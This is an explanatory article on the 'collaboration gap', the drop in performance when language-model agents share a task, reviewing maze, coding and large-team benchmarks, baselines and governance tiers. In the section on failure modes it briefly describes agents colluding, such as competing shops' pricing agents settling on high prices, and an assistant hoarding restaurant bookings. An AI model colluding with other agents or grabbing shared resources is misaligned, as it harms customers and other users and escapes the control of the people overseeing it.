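# The gap between AI agents' solo and joint performance as a safety concern

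## What is the gap between solo and joint performance?

The collaboration gap is the difference between how well an AI agent does a task alone and how well two or more agents do the same task together. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave it that name in *The Collaboration Gap*, after pairing language models on small mazes. In one of their transcripts, two copies of xAI's grok-3 model each received a map of the same maze with about half the squares blanked out. Together, the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other freely and had to agree on each move before making it.

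The first copy gave each square's coordinates as row then column, without saying so, and the second copy read them as column then row. The mismatch wasn't apparent at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), have the same coordinates in either order. It first caused a problem one square from the start. The first copy's map had an open path at row 1, column 2, which it called (1,2). The second copy took (1,2) to mean column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall.

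The first copy also made a simpler mistake by reporting both (1,2) and (2,1) as open, although its map left (2,1) blank. The problem with the coordinates, however, needs two agents, because a model with the full map can reach the goal whether it counts rows or columns first. Davidson and colleagues chose mazes that most models could solve alone, and nearly all the models they tested did worse with a copy of themselves.

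### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides each pass through the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, and observes what happened. A model that gives a single reply to a single prompt is not an agent under this definition, because it has no loop. In the maze, a copy can act only by writing the next message, whereas a coding agent can edit files and run programs, and a personal assistant can book a flight.

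Two runs of one model count as two agents. Each has its own context, the text the model can see as it writes, and information passes between contexts only through messages or something both agents can read. Two copies can therefore misunderstand each other despite identical training. Both copies of grok-3 presumably knew the same things about coordinates, but neither could know which convention the other had picked without asking.

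Agents also act on behalf of someone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls that party the principal, which may be a person, a group or some other body. Reid and colleagues define the principal as the party on whose authority the agent acts and who is ultimately responsible for its actions.

Solo performance is the score of one agent that has all the information the task needs. Joint performance is the score of two or more agents that have to produce the result together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, score every answer between 0 and 1, average over many attempts, and subtract:

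collaboration gap = solo performance − joint performance

For example, a hypothetical model that averages 0.9 alone and 0.6 with a copy of itself has a gap of 0.3. A negative gap would mean the agents did better together. Sun and colleagues call this gap the "collaboration tax", and other papers use the term "coordination cost".

Two agents running on the same model are a same-model pair, and two running on different models are a mixed pair. A mixed pair has two solo scores, and Sun and colleagues use the higher one in the subtraction. They therefore compare the pair's performance with what its stronger member would have done with all the information and no partner, which is a demanding standard when a strong model has to work with a weak one.

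In these experiments, the researchers split the information for each task between two agents so that finding the answer requires both parts. Otherwise, one agent could ignore its partner and solve the problem alone, and the experiment would show no gap. Davidson and colleagues note that a similar split can occur in real software work, where a codebase may be too large for one agent's context, or access rules may let each agent open only some of the files. Two coding agents in that position have to agree on folder structure, naming and package versions without either of them seeing everything.

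The two copies in the maze failed at grounding, which means making sure that they understood the same thing by what they said. Davidson and colleagues take the term from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who in 1991 described how people do this in conversation. (AI engineers also use "grounding" in a different sense, for tying a model's answers to source documents.) In a maze, the agents have to agree on where the start and the goal are, how to name a square, and exactly what a proposed move would do. People do much of this without noticing, by repeating a detail back or asking "the left one?", and the first copy of grok-3 could have done it with one sentence about rows and columns.

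When a developer tests an agent alone, the agent has everything it needs and no partner to misunderstand. The solo score published at release may therefore be a poor guide to how well the agent will work in a codebase or calendar that other agents are also changing. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact, so deployers have no joint score to compare with the solo one.

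### Orchestrators, peer teams and agents with different principals

Developers put agents together in different ways, and a gap does not mean quite the same thing in each.

In the most controlled arrangement, a single agent called the orchestrator is responsible for the whole task. It delegates parts of the task to subagents and receives their results, much as it would call a search tool. The subagents need not communicate with one another. Reid and colleagues note that commercial coding tools already work this way when they run subtasks in parallel. Misunderstandings can still arise at the hand-off, because a subagent may know only what the orchestrator wrote down for it. Some customer-service systems reduce this risk by passing along the customer's original request in full, so that the next agent has the same text as the last.

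In a peer team, no agent is in charge, and the agents message one another and work towards one goal, as the maze pair did. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions coding tools that now come with teams of agents that share a task list. Solo performance is a natural baseline for such a team because one agent with all the information could have attempted the whole job, so any shortfall comes from dividing it.

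Choosing a solo baseline is harder when each agent serves a different principal. Paliskara and colleagues study cases such as researchers whose agents draw on one limited computing budget, or patients whose agents book appointments at one clinic. Each agent has its own goal and nobody has given them a common one, but they all depend on the same resource. An agent that serves a single researcher with no rivals for the budget has an easier job than any member of the group, so its score makes a poor comparison. Paliskara and colleagues do run that condition where it makes sense, and call it "solo", but their main comparison is with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them. The coordinator faces the same shortage as the team and has all the requests in one context, which makes it the counterpart of the agent with the full map.

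The score in that comparison measures how well the group does as a whole. Even if the group did better under a coordinator, a user whose request mattered less than other people's might still prefer a separate agent that pushed hard for it. This conflict does not arise in a peer team with one goal.

### Who can set the rules

Even if we know where the agents' goals come from, we may not know who can step in when two of them misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues address this problem in a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. They sort systems into three tiers, based on the minimum common rules that bind any two agents in the system.

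Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference the following week. The chatbot looks up the dates and venue and passes a short written note to a second agent that makes bookings. The note is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Since the company controls both agents, it can fix this alone by replacing the note with a form and having the booking agent stop and ask whenever a field is empty.

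In federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The members may negotiate these rules, or a platform such as an online marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchanging an order for coffee, with the quantity given as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. This is the same kind of mix-up as in the maze, and a form does not prevent it, because both sides have a complete form and read it differently. The two companies have to agree on what the fields mean, since neither can impose its reading on the other.

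No single party governs an open environment, so any common rules come from standards that participants have chosen to adopt. A shopper's AI browser might contact a retailer's service agent about a refund, with no agreement between the two sides to rely on and no third party to vouch for either. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in this position to treat any unknown agent as possibly hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

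An organisation can enter a higher tier without choosing to. Reid and colleagues write that it does so by its own choice of where to deploy, but they also give a counterexample. A company may build a service agent for human customers and believe that it governs the entire system. When a customer sends an agent instead of typing in person, the system contains an agent that the company neither built nor controls, and the company may not notice.

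The tiers also do not correspond one-to-one with the arrangements. Two employees' scheduling agents serve different principals, but one employer may be able to set the rules for both. Contributors to an open-source project may share a goal and a codebase while each uses an agent that the others cannot inspect.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can go wrong, based on the agents' goals.

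Miscoordination happens when agents have the same clear objective but still cannot fit their actions together. The standard example is driving, where keeping left or keeping right is safe if everyone does the same, but dangerous if some drivers do one and some the other. The maze failure is also miscoordination, because either row-first or column-first coordinates would work if the agents all used the same convention. The agents' objective must be strictly the same, as it is for two agents that win or lose as a team. Two agents that each want a prize only one of them can win don't meet this condition, although their aims look alike.

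Conflict arises when agents have different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in which at least one party could have been better off without making the others worse off. This includes war and lawsuits, but also everyday cases. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town in a few minutes so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant did that, most people would find the restaurants fully booked, even though many tables would stand empty.

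Collusion is cooperation that other people have reason not to want. When the pricing agents of competing shops settle on high prices, the shops gain at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues add that this can happen without any developer intending it, since agents may learn that colluding is profitable. A small collaboration gap offers no protection against collusion, because colluding agents are working together well.

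The distinction affects which remedies can work. *Institutional AI* (2026), which builds on the same classification, treats miscoordination as an ordinary failure in which the agents do not reach their own objectives, so communication standards, shared conventions and better error handling can reduce it. In that account, conflict and collusion follow from the agents' incentives. An agreed coordinate system would have prevented the mix-up in the maze, but a shared convention like that would not stop two pricing agents from colluding, because they already understand each other.

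That division is probably too simple for agents with different principals. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that miscoordination can also occur when objectives overlap largely but not fully, which is roughly the situation of the researchers who share a computing budget. Each wants their own jobs finished, but all of them would lose if the budget were spent on work that nobody completed. If the budget runs out overnight, the agents may have competed for it, or they may not have told one another which jobs could wait.

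## How is the gap measured?

Sun and colleagues subtract the pair's score from the solo score. For a model M on a task T:

gap(M, T) = s_solo-full(M, T) − s_pair(M, T)

Here s_solo-full is the mean score of one agent with full information, and s_pair is the mean score of the same-model pair. Both scores allow partial credit. In a maze, a pair that gets halfway along the shortest route before it walks into a wall scores about 0.5.

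Ideally, the solo run and the pair's run would differ only in whether the agent has a partner. But a pair goes over the problem several times as its members write to each other, so Sun and colleagues let the solo agent review its answer once and change it. The review made almost no difference to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, but it raised the solo score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.899 to 0.945, because on path tasks the model found and removed detours in its route. Leaving out the review would lower Sonnet's solo score and so narrow its measured gap by 0.046. Sun and colleagues mistakenly write that leaving it out would, if anything, widen the gap.

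A pair stops when either agent says it has finished, or after 50 exchanges. A pair that reaches the limit receives the score of the best answer either agent proposed. Excluding the runs that reached the limit changed the average relative loss by less than one percentage point, so the limit explains little of the gap.

### Absolute and relative gaps

A loss of 0.2 is a quarter of a solo score of 0.8 but half of a solo score of 0.4. To compare tasks with different solo scores, Sun and colleagues also divide the gap by the solo score:

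relative gap = (s_solo-full − s_pair) / s_solo-full

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, use the same ratio for teams of up to 100 agents, and write it differently:

relative coordination cost = 1 − SR(N=k) / SR(N=1)

The success rate (SR) is the share of agents that submit the correct answer, and N is the number of agents. SR(N=k) is the success rate of a team of k agents that each hold one piece of the data, while SR(N=1) is the success rate of a single agent that has all of it. Every member of the team has to submit the answer, so an agent that stops too early lowers the score even if the others are right. A pair of agents solving a maze, however, submits only one answer between them.

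The relative gap is harder to interpret when the single agent does badly. Liu and colleagues increase the amount of data in proportion to team size, so the single agent compared with a team of 100 has 50 times as much to process as the one compared with a pair. On their simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, a single copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 96.7% of the time with a pair's worth of data, while pairs succeeded 82% of the time. With the data for 100 agents, the single copy succeeded 20% of the time and the teams 10%. The relative gap therefore rose from 15% to 50%, although the absolute gap fell from 14.7 percentage points to 10. Liu and colleagues treat the single agent as an upper bound on what a team could achieve, but that bound is weak when the agent fails 80% of the time.

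Ratios are also hard to interpret if scores can fall below zero, as they can in the original maze experiments. Davidson and colleagues score a route as (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance remaining from the last valid position. A pair that ends farther from the goal than it began gets a negative score, so its relative loss is more than 100%.

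Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare errors instead of successes. If P is the share of tasks solved, their task-level error amplification factor is

(1 − P_team) / (1 − P_solo)

If a model solves 90% of tasks alone and 60% in a team, its successes fall by a third, but its failures quadruple. An organisation that has to fix every failed booking will probably care more about the rise in failures. Kim and colleagues also report a much larger "trace-level" factor, 17.2 for teams whose members don't communicate. This factor is an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, so it does not mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

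### What the tasks must have in common

Sun and colleagues set four requirements for their tasks, three of which they take from Davidson and colleagues.

A single agent with full information should solve the task nearly every time. If it often fails, the pair's failures may have nothing to do with working together. If the solo agent and the pair both score close to zero, the gap will also be close to zero, however badly the pair coordinates. Two of the 32 tasks, a crossword and a puzzle about connecting matching numbers, were too hard for the solo agents, and Sun and colleagues treat those results as exploratory.

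The task must also require both halves of the information, and a program must be able to check the answer. Because the agents write in ordinary language, a separate language model first extracts their final answer from the conversation, and the program then scores it. For a maze, the program tries 16 combinations of starting corner, direction and axis order, so a pair can count rows from the bottom and loses credit only if its route is wrong under every combination. The language model could still misread the conversation, but Davidson and colleagues repeated the grading with other models and found little variation.

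Finally, the task must allow several equally good ways to express the same content, as with the row-first and column-first coordinates in the maze. If both agents already used one fixed format, either could send its half to the other, which would then be in the same position as the solo agent. The gap therefore tests whether the agents can settle on a shared description. Because the researchers chose tasks with room for misunderstanding, two agents that exchange the same content in an agreed format might show a smaller drop in performance.

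### Combining information and coordinating with a partner

An agent in a pair faces two difficulties that the solo agent does not. The information comes in two incomplete pieces, and someone else holds one of them. To separate these, Davidson and colleagues added a second solo test, in which one agent receives both half-blank maps and has to fit them together without a partner. Sun and colleagues use the same control for all their tasks. If s_solo-split is the score in that test, then:

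loss from combining = s_solo-full − s_solo-split

loss from coordinating = s_solo-split − s_pair

The two losses add up to the gap. Suppose the hypothetical model from earlier, which scored 0.90 alone and 0.60 with a copy of itself, scores 0.85 when it works alone from the two halves. Combining the halves then accounts for 0.05 of the gap, and coordinating with a partner accounts for the other 0.25. The total gap of 0.30 is a third of the solo score.

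The real figures are similar. Sun and colleagues attribute 80–86% of the gap to coordination, depending on the type of task. On spatial tasks such as mazes, 11 models averaged 0.748 with full information, 0.699 with the two halves and 0.426 in pairs, so coordination accounted for 85% of the loss.

Those averages can hide differences between models. Working alone, about a third of the models that Davidson and colleagues tested did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a full map. For these models, comparing the full-map score with the pair's score exaggerates how much difficulty they have working with a partner.

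"Coordinating" here also covers everything that changes when a second agent joins, including what each agent chooses to share, how it reads the other's messages and when it decides to stop. The control can show that most of the loss comes from coordinating, but not how much comes from each of these steps.

### Why a team can still beat a single agent

Sun and colleagues prove two propositions about the gap. The first is that a team cannot beat the best central policy, which is the best rule for choosing an answer when one decision-maker has all the team's information. Suppose two agents each have half of a map and choose a route together. A decision-maker with the whole map could divide it the same way, play both sides of the conversation and choose the same route. So the best central policy must be at least as good as anything the pair can do. Sun and colleagues base this on the economist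 Jacob Marschak's 1955 theory of teams, which deals with people who share a goal but have different information.

The second proposition is that the gap is positive exactly when the pair is worth less than its better member. In the notation of game theory:

v({1,2}) < max(v({1}), v({2}))

where v is the average score of whoever is inside the brackets. This restates the definition of the gap, and the proof is a single substitution, so it gives no further reason to expect a gap. It is also easy to misread. Each member's value is its score with the whole task, even though in the pair it holds only half. A pair can be "worth less than its better member" and still do far better than either agent could with its own half.

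In practice, teams sometimes beat a single agent. The first proposition compares teams with the best possible policy, and no real model is that good. An agent given the whole task can still overlook a constraint that would have come up in conversation. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each did slightly better in same-model pairs than alone, so their gaps were negative.

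Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a similar argument with information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) measures how much information the context C contains about the answer Y. The messages M cannot contain more, because the agents produce them from C and can lose information about Y but not add any. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

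Language models, however, often miss relevant details in a long or cluttered context. Tran and Kiela represent this by treating the information the model uses as a degraded version of C. The inequality does not guarantee that this degraded version reveals more than M does. If several agents each read a short section and pass on the relevant details, their messages may be more useful than what one agent picks up from the whole context.

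The first task requirement, choosing tasks that are easy for one agent, makes the gap much easier to interpret, but it excludes many tasks for which someone would have a good reason to use a team. When a single agent already solves a task nearly every time, a team has almost no room to improve. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

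### A worked example with two different models

One of the mixed pairs Sun and colleagues tested combines Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker OpenAI model. They list 0.869 for Sonnet, 0.352 for nano and 0.731 for the two together. The gap between the pair and its stronger member seems to be 0.138.

The score of 0.869 is for two copies of Sonnet working together, not for Sonnet alone. Sun and colleagues describe the single-model values as same-model pair scores in the main text but as solo scores in the appendix. The main text is correct, because their test of the review step gives Sonnet's solo score on the 32 tasks as 0.945. By their definition, the gap is therefore 0.945 − 0.731 = 0.214. Of this, 0.076 is the drop from one Sonnet to two working together, and 0.138 is the further drop when nano replaces one of them.

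The same pair can look like a failure or a success, depending on the comparison:

| Baseline for the Sonnet–nano pair | Baseline score | Pair's score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone, with full information | 0.945 | −0.214 |
| Two copies of Sonnet | 0.869 | −0.138 |
| Two copies of nano | 0.352 | +0.379 |

If one company supplies nano and another supplies Sonnet, the company with nano gets a much better result than it would if its agent were paired with a second nano, and the company with Sonnet gets a worse result than it would if its agent were paired with a second Sonnet.

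### Which baseline to use

The agents' joint performance can be compared with that of their best member or, when they serve different people, with that of a coordinator. For the researchers who share a computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues also calculate the best possible result, which shows how far the coordinator falls short of it.

The budget is a number of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A program searches the possible combinations of jobs for the most valuable set that fits the budget. With Claude Opus 5, peer teams achieved 30% of that value and the coordinator achieved 64%. The teams fell 34 points short of the coordinator and 70 points short of the optimum, so about half of the 70-point shortfall would remain even if one agent acted for everyone. The optimum is a harsh standard, because the program is given the exact value of each job, while the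 agents have to infer it from what users wrote about deadlines and consequences.

The comparison with a coordinator can also depend on whether the team and the coordinator receive the same instructions. In the clinic environment, where patients' agents arrange urgent appointments, Paliskara and colleagues gave the team's agents three extra instructions, including one not to offer an urgent patient any alternative to a same-day visit. With Opus 5, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. But the coordinator does not seem to have received these instructions, which might have helped it too. The result is therefore good evidence that instructions can improve a team, but much weaker evidence that separate agents are better than one.

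The comparison can also be unfair because teams usually generate more text than a single agent, and so use more computation. Tran and Kiela therefore give both the same budget of "thinking tokens", the tokens that a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The members of a team have to divide this budget among themselves. On questions that require several facts in sequence, the single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest. With 100 tokens, a team of debating agents averaged 0.370 and the single agent 0.290. With 500, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 0.390 to 0.380.

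However, equal budgets are hard to enforce. When Tran and Kiela used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below its allowance, while the team produced more because it called the model several times. Nominally equal budgets could therefore favour the team.

Even with matched budgets, whether a team outperforms a single agent depends on the task. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations and reported the team's relative change in performance. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator, whose members could search news and company filings in parallel, scored 0.631 against a single agent's 0.349, a gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a team whose members worked independently scored 0.170 against a single agent's 0.568, a loss of 70%.

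The financial gain may also have been expensive. Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as

(T_team − T_solo) / T_solo × 100%

where T is the number of turns taken. Across their experiments, the overhead for teams with an orchestrator was 285%, or nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The limit on iterations was the same, but the teams used more of it.

In both of these studies, a developer could choose between one agent and several. Two companies whose agents negotiate an order do not have that choice, because neither can give the other's private data to a single agent, whatever its token budget. A solo agent with full information is still a useful baseline for what the combined information could have achieved, but neither company could have deployed that agent.

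## How much do agents lose when they work towards one goal?

The gap varies widely, even when all the agents work towards the same goal. Two copies of GPT-5 solved mazes almost as well together as one did alone. Pairs of coding agents completed a little over half as many tasks as a single agent, and on some problems where the data was divided among the agents, teams of fifty succeeded at most a fifth as often as a single agent. Teams did better than one agent on other tasks, such as financial analysis. In a search for software flaws, agents that coordinated found far more than agents that worked independently.

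### Mazes

Davidson and colleagues published their maze results in November 2025 and presented a revised version in 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models. They tested 32 models from ten developers. Each model made 100 attempts alone with the full map, 100 alone with both half-maps, and 100 with a copy of itself. The mazes were six-by-six grids with walls in about 30% of the squares, and the shortest route averaged seven to nine steps. A pair had 50 turns and could make only one move at a time.

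With the full map, half the models solved nearly every maze. Almost all of them did worse in pairs, some only slightly, while others hardly ever finished. The table gives results for nine same-model pairs. The score includes partial credit for getting closer to the goal, while the last column counts only complete, correct routes.

| Same-model pair | Mean score | Correct routes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
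| Grok-3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

Partial credit makes the weaker pairs look better than they were. GPT-4.1 mini can solve these mazes alone, but two copies working together reached the goal by a valid route in only one run out of a hundred. Their pair score was still 0.39, which could be misread as the ability to do about 40% of the job. The difference may not matter for a maze, but a half-finished booking or code change can be useless, and for such tasks the last column is the better measure.

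Davidson and colleagues found that distilled models lost the most. Developers distill a model by training a smaller one to imitate it, which gives them a cheaper version. GPT-5 pairs scored 0.99 and GPT-5 nano pairs 0.38, and there is a similar drop from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash-Lite. However, distilled models are also smaller, so it is hard to tell whether size or distillation is responsible. Grok-3 mini, which xAI reportedly built small instead of distilling, did far better in pairs than the full Grok-3, which is consistent with distillation being the cause. But GPT-5 mini is distilled, and its pairs scored 0.86, well above Claude Sonnet 4, which is not distilled. Distillation may well increase the loss, but knowing that a model is distilled isn't enough to predict how it will do.

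GPT-5 is the main exception to the gap, and its results were better than the table suggests. Davidson and colleagues found that its few failed runs occurred because the program that reads the routes misinterpreted correct answers. They also tried larger mazes, since the original ones may have been too easy to expose a weakness in such a strong model. GPT-5 pairs lost very little on mazes of eight by eight and ten by ten squares, while the other strong models in that test dropped considerably. At least one model from 2025 could therefore do this task about as well with a copy of itself as alone.

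In a mixed pair, the result also depends on which model writes first. When OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 and 52% of its routes were correct. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, the pair scored 0.62 and 31% of its routes were correct. The pair did worse than two copies of o3 in both orders, although o3 could have refused any bad move its partner proposed.

A pair can also score below or above what its weaker model scores with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.28 or 0.32 together, depending on the order, which is lower than either scored with its own copy. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 with its own copy, but when it followed Grok-3 mini, the pair scored 0.90. A test with copies of one model can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well that model will do with someone else's.

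### Two agents in one codebase

Mazes are a deliberately simple task. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on programming work. A team from Stanford and the software company SAP released the benchmark in January 2026, with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two features to the same version of a library. In one example, the first agent must keep an image editable after it is saved, and the second must add automatic backups when a file is overwritten. Both changes affect the code that saves images.

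The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines each. Eight of the researchers wrote them so that the two in each task can work together, and checked this by writing a single solution that includes every feature for that version of the library. But the obvious ways of writing two features often conflict, as the researchers' own separate solutions do in 77% of the tasks.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see what the other has changed. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features in one copy of the code.

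| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The relative losses in the table come from the number of tasks each model solved. Khatua and colleagues themselves give three different figures for the overall loss: 30% on average in the abstract, "around 50%" for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the introduction, and 41% in an appendix.

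The 50% figure rounds the results in the first two rows. It compares solo rates of 47–48% with a joint rate of 25%, although the measured joint rates were 28% and 26%. The 41% figure covers all five models and adjusts for task difficulty. To calculate it, Khatua and colleagues sort the tasks into ten bands, from those that most models solve alone to those that hardly any do, and weight each band equally. The five models solved 1,039 tasks alone and 558 in pairs, so the unadjusted loss is 46%.

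Khatua and colleagues don't show how they derived the 30% in their abstract. It matches neither the average relative loss nor the average absolute loss, which is about 15 percentage points. The abstract therefore seems to understate the result. The best estimate for the two strongest models is a loss of 42–45%.

The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks, single agents rarely succeeded, so pairs could not do much worse. This also explains why the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, has the smallest relative loss in the table. It solved only 41 of the 652 tasks alone and 30 in pairs, so its 27% loss is a difference of 11 tasks.

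Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, summed up the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*: "A single model is better than two agents sharing the work." Newer results support this for the original arrangement, but not for every arrangement. *Relic* (September 2026), which describes a system for organising teams of agents, compares three ways of running Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent solved 26 tasks. Two agents in CooperBench's standard arrangement solved 13, half as many, so the gap had not shrunk with a newer model. Two agents organised by the Relic system solved 28.

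A difference of two tasks out of 47 is too small to show that the Relic pair was better than one agent. But the Relic pair did much better than the standard pair, which used the same model and divided the work the same way. Relic's developers ran this comparison on their own system, so an independent replication would make it more convincing.

*Relic* also has results for the full benchmark, where the best published arrangement of two equal agents solved 277 of 469 tasks, or 59%. This isn't comparable with the 28% that GPT-5 scored in January, because the later figure leaves out tasks that Relic's developers judged to be broken. There is also no solo score to compare it with, so the gap can't be calculated.

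### Larger teams

The loss usually grows with the number of agents. Khatua and colleagues found that the success rate on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Some of this decline might have nothing to do with coordination. If each agent added its own feature, as in the main experiment, larger teams had more code to get right. Suppose that each feature works or fails independently. If two features both work 68.6% of the time, one works about 83% of the time, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below these. With so few tasks, the size of the extra loss is uncertain, but the additional agents do seem to have interfered with each other's work.

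Liu and colleagues tested much larger teams in *SILO-BENCH*, published in March 2026. They divide the data for a computing problem equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. The 30 problems fall into three levels according to how much the agents need to communicate:

- On the first level, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number in a list.
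- On the second, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. To calculate a running total, an agent needs the total from the agent before it.
- On the third, any agent may need data from any other, as when the team has to sort a long list.

Teams of two agents running GPT-OSS-120B lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's success rate, depending on the level. Teams of fifty lost 80–100% on the second and third levels. Liu and colleagues publish these relative losses only for GPT-OSS-120B, but they write that the trends were similar for the other two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek did best overall, succeeding 62% of the time on the first level and 12% on the third, averaged over all team sizes.

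The losses for fifty agents need some caution, because a single agent often fails with that much data too, so the difference between levels is more informative. According to Liu and colleagues, a single agent did only about 15 percentage points worse on the third level than on the first, while DeepSeek's teams did 50 points worse. With 100 agents, these teams still succeeded more than 40% of the time on the first level, but on the third they never succeeded with 50 or more. Large teams can apparently still manage a problem if one agent only has to collect short results, but not if every agent needs all the others' data.

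The scoring is also strict. When Liu and colleagues gave credit for answers that were close to correct, DeepSeek's average on the first level rose from 62% to 88%. The loss would therefore be much smaller for someone who needs a rough estimate than for someone who needs the exact number. The researchers ran each combination of problem, model, team size and way of communicating once, so the average for one model at one level and one team size comes from 30 runs.

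In the experiments so far, each agent lacked something that its partners knew. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a paper from February 2026, finds that teams did up to 41.1% worse than their most capable member. They did worse even when the researchers told them who their expert was. Such a team could match the expert by submitting the expert's answer, so missing information doesn't explain the loss. The 41.1% is the largest loss in the study, not a typical one. Still, the result suggests that adding agents can reduce performance even when one of them could have done the job alone.

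### Could the experiments themselves create the gap?

A pair might fail because it ran out of turns, because its instructions were poor, or because the researchers chose an unusual task.

Turn limits explain very little of the loss. In the maze experiments, Davidson and colleagues found that conversations typically ended after 20 to 40 messages, well before the limit of 50, and that failed runs rarely reached it. In one exception, Claude Opus 4.1 visited almost every open square and used all 50 turns to reach the goal. The messages were also short, with a median of under 100 tokens, so the conversations fitted easily into the models' contexts.

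The coding agents could each take up to 100 actions, and Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised this limit. Some agents spent as much as a fifth of their actions on messages, but since the limit applied to each agent, two agents could take more actions between them than one agent building both features.

Prompts are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. In both the solo and joint maze prompts, Davidson and colleagues told agents that the game was timed and that they should "hurry up", so that line can't explain the gap on its own. But hurrying is riskier for pairs, which have to agree on how to name the squares before they can move safely. An agent under time pressure might skip that step. The researchers acknowledge that other instructions would probably suit some models better, but they did try to keep agents from being too agreeable with each other. Models usually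 treat incoming messages as coming from a user and tend to defer to users too much, so each agent was told that it was talking to another agent, and the messages were labelled accordingly.

Khatua and colleagues went further and rewrote their prompt several times to address the failures they saw. In the final version, they tell the agents that their work will be merged, ask them to share their plans early with exact line numbers, and require a status report at the end. These changes made the agents plan together earlier and reduced some kinds of conflict, but Khatua and colleagues call the overall improvement marginal and conclude that the wording did not cause most of the errors. Small changes in wording probably do make little difference, though the Relic result suggests that larger changes in how the agents work together can matter a great deal.

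Measurement errors also made a few models look worse than they were. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up and explored the maze separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid, but the grading program couldn't track this. Cohere's Command A tended to announce too early that it had reached the goal, which ended the run, so Davidson and colleagues treat its score as a lower bound. These errors were limited to particular models, so they can't explain why nearly all 32 did worse in pairs.

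In the coding experiments, the result depends more on how the program merges the two agents' changes. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs would have succeeded on 20.4% of the tasks. Khatua and colleagues raised this to 26.6% by keeping both sides of every conflict, and then to 27.9% by using a small language model to clean up what remained. Their headline figure is therefore already generous, and formatting clashes are unlikely to explain the rest of the gap.

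The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Davidson and colleagues accept that mazes leave out much of real collaboration, but they regard their result as a lower bound. They argue that if agents have trouble with a six-by-six maze, the gap may well be wider in complex projects. That is plausible but not certain, because agents on real projects also get help that the maze pairs didn't have, such as error messages, automatic tests and standard file formats. A pair that has confused rows and columns in a program may find out as soon as it runs the code.

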